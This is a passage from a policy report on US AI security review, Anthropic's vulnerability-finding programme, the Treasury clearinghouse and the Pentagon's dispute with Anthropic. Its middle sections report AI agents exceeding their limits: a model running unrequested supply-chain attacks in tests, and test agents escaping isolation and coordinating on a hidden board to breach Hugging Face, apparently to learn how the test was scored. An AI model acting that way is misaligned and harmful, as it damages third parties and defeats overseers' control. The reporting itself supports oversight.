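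Anthropic published results for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, in a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It also published results on a dashboard that it updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The partners' results come from a survey. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) gives the number of patches.

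| Software | Flaws | Fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open source, serious flaws only, by 22 May | 530 reported to maintainers | 75 (14%) | Anthropic |
| Open source, all flaws, by 2 November | 5,087 reported to maintainers | 629 (12%) | Anthropic |
| Partners' software and open source together, by early October | about 135,000 | more than 9,300 patches (about 7%) | Punto Informatico |

The survey covers only 33 organisations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. The 7% is approximate because one patch can fix several flaws.

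Defenders do best when they can repair their own code. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic counted 421 patched open-source flaws in early September and 629 on 2 November, an increase of about 26 a week. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the flaws already reported.

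VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, takes a harsher view. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by its researcher Patrick Garrity, reports that only 217 of the 37,966 flaws that Claude models had found were marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The 217 is probably too low, since Garrity traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. Most of the 37,966 are candidates that Anthropic hasn't yet reported, so their maintainers had no chance to act on them. But the backlog is still a problem, because a flaw that Anthropic knows about and hasn't reported stays open.

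Garrity's criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. He also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, and suspects that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number is equally consistent with defenders having fixed the flaws in time.

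A head start also requires that attackers lack a similar tool. The security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic won't release the details that would settle the matter (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). If he is right, keeping one model from the public protects little. Anthropic expects the advantage to shrink. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. From January 2027 it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws (Help Net Security, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, 2026).

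Order 14409 gives trusted partners the model only after the 30-day government review, so the review doesn't directly help defenders outside the government. If a comparable Chinese model is due on a date that Washington can't change, the review also shortens the partners' head start by up to 30 days. Giving partners access at the same time as the government would avoid this.

The government can still add to a company's own programme. It could bring in developers that would otherwise release their models to everyone at once, and it knows which power stations and banks matter most. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider programme with three levels of access. Anthropic and the US government now jointly vet applicants for the highest level, which is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and transfers between banks.

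### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Many defenders can't use a model like Mythos well even if they get access to it. A rural hospital, for example, runs software that other companies wrote, so it needs their patches. To help with this, Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that "coordinates and deconflicts scanning", confirms flaws and helps decide which to fix first. Deconflicting means keeping several organisations from searching the same code and sending the same report to a maintainer who is already overworked.

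The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and announced that it had already begun collecting and ranking flaws. The White House gave no numbers, and the government does not seem to have published a count of flaws received or patches delivered since then.

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build Gold Eagle's platform for vulnerability reports, and officials plan to use closed models, including Mythos, to search for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026). The Treasury and CISA have since launched software that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Valid reports then go to CISA's existing system for contacting the makers of the affected software, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).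 This should save maintainers some work, but they still have to write the patches.

Participation is voluntary, and companies also have reasons not to take part. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (National Law Review, 2026) warned in July that the main legal protections for companies that share cyber information would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed them. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) thinks a bank that reports its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Without published results, there is no good evidence yet that Gold Eagle has made the country safer.

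### What the government learns

Officials who test a model before its release can learn what it can do without relying on the developer's description. They can then warn hospitals, strengthen their own networks and prepare for foreign models with the same capabilities.

The UK's AI Security Institute runs such tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete many steps in a row. Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of the institute's ranges from start to finish, according to Anthropic's May report. The result suggests that Mythos was ahead at carrying out a whole attack. It doesn't refute Schneier's view that other models find flaws just as well, because finding a flaw is only one of the steps.

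The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters for cyber requests switched off. The Next Web reported in September that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software or a supplier that the target relies on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the systems it hit were outside the task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. The tests ran in a simulation, and ordinary users get Astra with the filters on. But the results show what a model does without being told to, which a score for hacking ability would not show.

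American testers could repeat a finding like this within 30 days, but rarer behaviour would be much harder to catch. If a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, testers need ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. That is 9 runs at Astra's rate, 47 at the older model's, and about 3,000 for behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs. If, for illustration, each run took ten hours, testers would have to keep about 42 going at once to finish 3,000 in 30 days. They would also have to find which records contained something dangerous.

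Computing power is probably the easier problem, since the developer can lend it. Skilled staff are scarcer. CAISI is small, and the NSA's capacity is secret. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centres, including MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and Pentagon contracts. With their help the United States could plausibly match the British work, though CAISI alone probably could not do so for every covered model.

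Opponents can accept all this and still object to delaying a model's release. If the last weeks of training don't change a model much, the government learns as much from an unfinished version as from the finished one, so the need for this knowledge strongly supports early access but does little to justify holding back a finished product.

### Do customers trust tested models more?

Customers can't inspect an AI model for hidden weaknesses, so a credible test could persuade a cautious buyer to choose an American model over a cheaper Chinese one. If enough foreign buyers did so, security review would increase the American share of the world market.

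No public survey or purchasing data seems to show whether this happens. Customers also couldn't easily act on such a preference today, because reviews can stay secret. Even for Astra, whose review OpenAI disclosed, the public doesn't know which tests the review included or how Astra performed.

The nearest precedent is FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Outside assessors examine a service, and government officials decide whether to authorise it. Suppliers go through this process to sell to federal agencies. A large buyer can therefore create demand for tested products by refusing untested ones, but FedRAMP isn't evidence that private customers would pay more for tested products.

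Secrecy is the main obstacle to building trust through security review. A bank can't show its supervisor a classified result, and an insurer can't use one to set a premium. A foreign hospital may even be uneasy about an approval from the NSA, which spies on foreign networks and could have reasons not to disclose a weakness it finds. The British institute's figures for Astra suggest that a tester can publish useful results without giving attackers instructions. Unless American agencies also publish such results, their reviews can do little to increase trust in a model, even if they make it safer.

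### What a serious accident would cost

Supporters of security review fear a case like the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes that killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the aircraft from March 2019 to November 2020, which gave Airbus, Boeing's foreign rival, a 20-month advantage. An AI model that helped someone cause a disaster could be suspended in a similar way, and legislators might then impose much stricter rules on AI companies. But regulators had certified the MAX before the crashes, so the case is also a warning against relying on approval.

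Suppose a review delays a model by 30 days, and a serious accident would take that model off the market for a year. If each lost day costs the same, the review prevents more loss than it causes when it lowers the chance of such an accident by more than 8 percentage points (30 divided by 365). That is a large reduction for one review to achieve. But an accident at one company could also stop the others. If five equally large developers had to withdraw their models for a year, a reduction of 1.6 points would be enough. Counting the harm to victims lowers the required reduction further.

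The most serious known accident of 2026 is weak evidence for this argument. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

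In response to the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, Lieu introduced his kill-switch bill, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. But OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the attack, and its revenue reportedly grew by nearly 50% that quarter. The accident doesn't seem to have reduced the country's lead by much. An accident that killed people might have led to a very different response.

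Catching the problem would have required checking the test environment before the test began, for example whether the agents could reach the internet or one another. A review before release would have come too late. Government testers run the same risk when they switch off a model's safeguards and let it attack simulated networks, so they need to check their test environments as much as the companies do.

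Even for released models, a review can prevent only the accidents that its tests cover, and the order's benchmark covers only hacking. People can also find ways around a model's safeguards after its release, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Users will try more tricks than a team of testers can in a month. Officials therefore need a procedure for weaknesses found after release, which should give the developer time to repair a minor one before anyone orders a shutdown.

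### A review that both sides could accept

Supporters of security review want thorough tests, and opponents want prompt, predictable releases. These aims conflict less than they appear to in the argument over Order 14409. Even Loesel, who opposed the planned review, accepted a few weeks of voluntary testing. Four changes to the review would give each side much of what it wants.

| Feature | What supporters gain | What opponents gain | Present arrangement |
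|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Pressure on the government to provide enough testers | A latest possible release date | Access for up to 30 days, but no deadline for an answer |
| Published criteria | Results that customers can understand | A standard to build to, and grounds for contesting a mistake | Classified benchmark and unpublished framework |
| Early start | More time for tests | Less waiting once the model is finished | Officials reportedly prefer models that are almost ready |
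| Common rules | Fewer gaps for dangerous models | No advantage for a rival that skips the review | Voluntary, with open models reportedly left out |

A deadline helps developers only if the government can't extend it by starting late, so the period should run from the day the developer offers the model. If the testers haven't answered in time, the developer can go ahead, as OpenAI proposed.

De Mooy's public screen and the Federation of American Scientists' criteria for trusted partners would let developers and partners know how the rules apply to them. The agencies could also publish a list of the dangers they test for and a short summary of each result, while keeping the test questions secret.

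Starting the review early would save the most time. If officials tested a nearly finished model for 25 days while its engineers were still working on it, then spent five days checking the final version, the developer would wait five days instead of 30. The short check would be enough only if the last stage of training didn't change the model much, so the agencies would have to say in advance how large a change requires a new test. If trusted partners also got the model early, they could begin repairs during the same weeks.

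Common rules mean equally capable models from different developers get the same tests and deadline. The threshold for review would also have to rise as the best freely downloadable Chinese models improve.

This leaves open what happens if testers find on the last day that a model can shut down a power grid, and the developer replies that its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's plan would let the developer release the model and publish its reasons, while Anthropic's would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop the release. People who worry most about a reckless company want someone in government to be able to refuse, but others want the developer to have the final decision because they worry more about a mistaken or politically motivated official. Opponents also have reason to fear that a voluntary review will become mandatory. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump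 Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) welcomes the order's benchmark partly because a workable mandatory system would need one.

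## Does the government favour some developers over others?

Opponents of a mandatory review fear that officials would use it to reward some companies and punish others. The best evidence for this fear is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A federal judge found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, although an appeals court then upheld a closely related measure. There is much less evidence that officials have deliberately helped OpenAI.

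### Three explanations for unequal treatment

Officials favour or punish a developer deliberately when they treat it differently because of who runs it or what its managers have said. A neutral rule applies to every company but may still burden some more than others. As a customer, the government may also prefer one supplier for its price, quality or contract terms, as any buyer might.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
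|---|---|---|
| Deliberate favour or punishment | Officials state such a motive, give a rival terms they denied the developer, or go further than their stated reason requires | Rivals in the same position get the same treatment |
| Neutral rule with unequal effects | The same rule costs one kind of company much more | Exemptions or practical help remove the difference |
| Ordinary choice of supplier | The agency states its needs and stops buying from a company that won't meet them | The agency also tries to stop others from buying |

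The Pentagon may have had good reason to change suppliers and also used the change to make an example of Anthropic.

### The contract dispute

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, according to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company signed a $200 million contract with the department that July. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that in September the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and that the talks broke down. The department insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon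 attacks without a human decision.

The Pentagon describes a longer list of prohibited uses. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He may have meant the company's standard terms rather than its last offer. The difference matters because a supplier that refuses only two particular uses can still do most of what a defence ministry needs, whereas one that refuses all weapons work is of little help.

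Both of Anthropic's remaining limits go further than the law. American agencies can buy some commercial data about people's movements and internet use without a warrant, and an AI model could combine such data into detailed profiles of millions of people. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department can change the policy. A contract for all lawful uses would have allowed some of what Anthropic wanted to exclude.

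On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth signed a formal determination that Anthropic's Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Defense Department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

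### Who decides how the military uses a model

Michael argues that Claude is a risk to the supply chain if neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers, many of which make weapons, can use it for the work they do. He also argues that a company that sells the army a truck doesn't decide where the army drives it, and that voters can't remove the managers of an AI company if they dislike its decisions about war.

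A software supplier also keeps more influence over its product after the sale than a truck supplier does. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and a refusal in the middle of an operation could endanger soldiers. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this concern, writing that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block work the department considered necessary and permitted under the contract (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

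Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that the military, not private companies, must make operational decisions. He says the two exceptions concern broad areas of use. He also says today's frontier models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A manufacturer that knows its product's weaknesses has good grounds to warn a buyer against a dangerous use, and perhaps to refuse to sell for that use. This reason is weaker for surveillance, where Anthropic objects that Claude might be too effective.

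Anthropic can also point out that the Pentagon had a simpler remedy, which was to let the contract end and buy from someone else. The supply-chain risk label also restricts other companies that do defence work.

The Pentagon can defend part of that restriction. If a contractor builds Claude into a targeting system, the department depends on Anthropic whether or not it has a contract with the company. But Trump also told civilian agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon's reason doesn't apply to most of those agencies because they have nothing to do with weapons.

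The military kept using Claude during the dispute. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's models supported American operations in the Iran war after talks had collapsed. This makes it harder to believe that officials saw the product as an immediate danger. They could reply that they had no replacement ready and were trying to end their dependence on one reluctant supplier. By mid-June the department had moved most of its AI work to other models, and it said it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", Fortune reported. Large buyers normally try to avoid relying on a single supplier.

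### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and the company had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit), panel of three |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by 2 to 1 |
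| Source of the risk under the law | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Claim of retaliation | Accepted | Rejected |
| Present effect | Permanent injunction against this designation | Designation in force for defence work |

Judge Lin decided that a company that openly enforces its contract terms isn't an adversary engaged in sabotage. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a copy of an ABC News story, quotes her as writing that the government's actions reflected "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. This is the strongest evidence of deliberate punishment because the finding came from a judge rather than a competitor or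 political opponent.

The appeals court applied a broader law. The majority read "manipulate" to include training restrictions into a model. It had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision and said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. Both courts can therefore be right, since the first designation could be unlawful retaliation even if the second law allows the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic.

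Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points to weaknesses in the evidence. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after the department had installed it. The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited occasions when Claude had refused the government's requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. An update would presumably take effect only after the department installed it, so the department could test it first.

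Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. Trump nominated both judges in the majority, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, nominated Henderson.

Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation under the majority's reading, the definition covers OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic, and the Defense Secretary has to choose whom to act against. He must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure would work, but courts tend to defer to the executive on such questions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* notes that the power could now reach any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict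 with the government's operational needs.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for the case to be reheard by the same panel or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, and that Hegseth skipped the law's steps for notice and reply. The majority had called the procedural failings harmless because a proper process wouldn't have changed his decision. Anthropic also says that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process and that the majority ignored evidence of retaliation.

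The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee a different result.

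### OpenAI's agreement for classified systems

Late on 27 February, hours after Trump had turned against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to run models on the Pentagon's classified network. The Pentagon expected to lose its main model for classified work, so it had an ordinary reason to want another one quickly. But the timing also made it look as if the government had replaced a company that criticised it with a friendlier one.

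The contract passages that OpenAI published allow the department to use the models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to law and policy as they exist today, so its limits would stay in place even if the rules changed. After criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording in early March against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that the models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of its own safeguards, and that employees with security clearances would stay involved.

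| | Anthropic's last position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All uses except two | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Human control where law or policy requires it |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No deliberate domestic surveillance, in line with existing law |
| If the Pentagon loosens its weapons policy | Limit stays | Limit stays at today's standard, according to OpenAI |

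The Pentagon got terms on autonomous weapons from OpenAI that Anthropic wouldn't give, because the department's present policy doesn't ban such weapons. Its choice of OpenAI is therefore consistent with ordinary purchasing. The two companies' positions on surveillance look much closer. If officials accepted from OpenAI in March roughly what they had refused from Anthropic in February, that would be evidence of favouritism. However, OpenAI's wording relies on existing law, and lawyers could disagree about how much it adds to that law.

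OpenAI didn't ask for exclusive treatment. Altman called on the department to offer every developer the same terms, and the company opposed the designation of Anthropic. This position also served OpenAI's interests, since officials could later use the same power against it. In June the same administration made OpenAI delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of favouring the company.

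The government's treatment of Anthropic has been mixed. While calling the company a risk, Michael also described its Mythos model as "a separate national security moment" because of its skill at finding and repairing software flaws. Officials plan to use Mythos in the Treasury's clearinghouse. They also invited Anthropic to the accord meeting on 3 December alongside OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, according to CNA. The Pentagon treats Anthropic much worse than other parts of the government do, so the Pentagon's conduct is weak evidence of how the agencies in charge of security review would behave.

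### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports, but no court has established that figure.

Direct government sales can't explain most of a loss of billions of dollars for Anthropic. In the prospectus for its share offering, the company put them at less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Its revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate, which would put government sales below about $680 million a year. The rest of the loss would have to come from defence contractors, customers who avoid a company in trouble with the government, or contracts that Anthropic expected to win later.

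Contractors could account for much of any drop in Claude's use. Lawyers advise them to look for indirect uses of Claude as well as direct ones. A company that makes aircraft parts, for example, may find that its accounting software sends documents to Claude. It may then drop the software even for civilian work, because managing one supplier is simpler than managing two.

Anthropic's total revenue shows little sign of crippling harm. Particle News reports that in the months around the designation, annualised revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing, just before the Fable controls of June. Revenue grew another 47% from the second quarter to the third. Investors then put $81.3 billion into the public offering, although Anthropic warned in its prospectus of possible "material revenue losses" from the dispute.

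Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames this mainly on the products. He cites concerns about how long Fable retains customers' data, users' dislike of several Opus models, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He is a commentator with no access to Anthropic's sales records, so this is an informed guess.

Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of the effect of Michael's interview. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, their first day of trading, and closed at $97.17. They were about 10% below that close before the market opened the next day, when the interview took place. But they had already fallen the day before, so traders had other reasons to sell.

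Anthropic might have grown faster without the designation, but its growth still shows that the Pentagon can't easily ruin a developer that gets nearly all its revenue elsewhere. A start-up that sells mainly to defence contractors would be much more vulnerable.

OpenAI's gain is even harder to measure because the value of its classified agreement isn't public. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A contract of that size would equal about 2% of what OpenAI reportedly earns in a quarter, though experience with classified work may help it win larger contracts.

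### The framework that only some companies have seen

The administration showed the framework for security review to a select group of companies in August. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that only a few people have seen it and that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. Semafor noted that companies without a briefing could find it hard to decide whether to take part, since they wouldn't know what they were agreeing to.

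Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the White House's AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised the letter. The signatories include groups that usually oppose regulation, such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and consumer groups that usually support it, such as Public Citizen. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that a framework known only to the largest companies could distort the market and "enable regulatory capture", meaning that an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. The signatories accept that some parts may have to stay secret, but want the standards, requirements and procedure made public.

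Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reports that two Democratic senators also asked officials in October about the industry's influence on the framework.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued when it didn't get them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed the request to the framework's text, the terms for joining the clearinghouse, the names of trusted partners and the legal basis for both schemes. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government did so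 despite an agreement with the group in September.

The government had to list what it withheld, and the list describes the framework as seven pages long and dated 31 July. Officials cited exemptions for classified information, information that other laws protect, and internal deliberations and legal advice. The exemption for deliberations and legal advice is a weak reason to withhold a finished policy, because courts don't usually let agencies hide rules they already apply. Classification is a stronger reason, and judges rarely overrule it.

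### The incumbent-advantage argument

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the framework benefits established companies over smaller or newer ones. A developer that knows how the review works can plan its tests, staff and launch date around it, while its competitors have to guess. The order also directs agencies to design the framework with AI developers, so the largest companies may have influenced it before smaller ones knew what it contained.

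A review would burden small companies more even if everyone could read the rules. Suppose it costs a developer $5 million in staff time and computing power. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much in about 40 minutes, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million a year needs more than five weeks.

Most start-ups will never face a review, however, because the framework reportedly covers only the most advanced closed models. Today the review mainly burdens the incumbents, and a competitor that stays below the threshold can release its models at once. A smaller company is at a disadvantage once it gets close to the frontier. Its investors will ask whether its next model will need a review and how long that might take. The company can't answer them, while OpenAI can draw on its experience with Astra.

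Defenders of secrecy say it protects the benchmark from foreign spies and from developers who would train their models to pass it. This is a good reason to keep the tests secret, but it doesn't explain why officials can't publish what the tests cover, the steps of the review, the criteria for choosing partners or the way to contest a decision.

Some of these details might reveal capabilities. For example, if officials published a requirement for extra checks on models that can attack industrial control systems, readers would learn that the government's tests can measure this skill. But the government told Protect Democracy that it couldn't reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release. That is difficult to believe, because company managers have already heard about the procedure in a meeting.

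Secrecy also makes deliberate favouritism harder to detect. If two developers submit similar models and one waits a week while the other waits two months, the second may not know how short its rival's wait was. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that a rulebook can restrain companies only if outsiders know the rules. Rocco's *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House* and a companion statement, also by Rocco, set out this argument as part of the group's campaign to have the rules published. Publication would also protect officials, who could show that they had followed the rules.

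### What trusted partners gain

Trusted partners get early access so that they can repair their systems, but the access is also worth money. Suppose two companies sell security testing, and only one is a partner. With six weeks of early access, the partner can find flaws that its competitor's older tools miss, win customers and build its service around the new model before the general release.

This advantage can become almost continuous. If a new leading model appears every 49 days, and partners get each one 42 days early, a partner has a better model than a rival without early access for 42 days out of every 49, or 86% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because not every model will need a review and a partner may not get access to every developer's models. Early access also has drawbacks, since partners have to work with unfinished safeguards and report problems.

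Because the order contains no criteria for choosing partners, the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies "proactively" if they wanted to become one, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a legal commentary from June. This suggests that organisations that can afford to lobby are more likely to be chosen. A large bank can pay lawyers to make its case in Washington, but a rural hospital probably can't, even though it may need the help more.

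The commentary also argues that leading developers and the White House could restrict the best models to a circle of partners indefinitely. The order doesn't rule this out, but Fable 5.2, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon have all since reached ordinary customers, which counts against it as a prediction. Lasting exclusion is a more realistic danger for models with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos, which the public has never been able to use.

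No public evidence shows that officials have chosen partners to reward political allies, but outsiders cannot check this without the names that officials have withheld. The Federation of American Scientists' idea of choosing partners by their function would help prevent such favouritism. A power company, for example, would qualify because it runs a grid, regardless of what its managers think of the President. The agencies could also require partners to use early access only to protect their own systems, which would remove most of the commercial benefit. But that requirement would also shut out security companies that protect hundreds of small hospitals, so a better rule might admit several competing security companies at the same time.

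### Do large developers want rules that shut out rivals?

Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that act as an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Many smaller companies also prefer light regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) describes founders and investors in San Francisco who expected the government's hands-off approach to raise profits for makers of AI defence and security products. They have a financial interest in this view, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in theirs.

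Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed rules for large companies or the most capable models, which suggests that they don't want regulation mainly to crush start-ups. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed transparency requirements for companies with annual revenue of about $100 million or annual spending of about $1 billion on research and equipment. It then endorsed California's law on frontier AI, which imposes its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million whose models use more than 10²⁶ calculations in training. OpenAI's plan for compulsory testing also covers only the most capable models.

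A company that can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ calculations isn't small. One Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so the training run takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million before salaries, data or failed experiments.

The thresholds are therefore good evidence against the simplest version of the claim. But a company with $600 million in revenue would face the same duties as a rival a hundred times its size. The thresholds also do not help large developers of open-weight models, who may be unable to comply with a rule that developers of closed models find easy.

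| Possible requirement | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Possible | Possible |
| Watch for misuse | The developer can check requests | The developer can't see what others do on their own machines |
| Repair a weakness later | One update protects every user | Users can keep the old version |
| Keep safeguards in place | The developer controls them | Users can train them away |
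| Shut the model down | Possible | Impossible once others have copies |

A rule that requires only testing before release treats developers of open-weight and closed models alike, but one that requires a working off-switch amounts to a ban on powerful open-weight models, even if it doesn't mention them. Such a ban would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic by removing competitors that push down the prices of closed models. Chinese developers outside American jurisdiction would continue, so the main losers could be American companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines.

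Nobody can withdraw a dangerous open-weight model once it is released, which is a security reason to treat such models more strictly, whoever profits. For now, though, the August framework reportedly exempts open-weight developers, which favours them over their competitors.

Large developers also disagree about regulation. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies are among the richest in the industry, reportedly lobbied against the order in May, while OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for compulsory rules. If regulation protected every incumbent, all four companies would have reason to want it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the leading closed models, so their safety arguments deserve the closest scrutiny when they call for requirements that only closed models can meet.

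## Cooperation among rivals: agreements to slow down, the White House accord and antitrust law

Developers that fear being undercut by less careful rivals could agree with them to take the same safety precautions, without waiting for a government rule. But an agreement to slow down may protect the developers' profits as well as the public, so American antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to.

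### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, courts apply a per se rule to some agreements, such as price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to cut output, and condemn them without looking at their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

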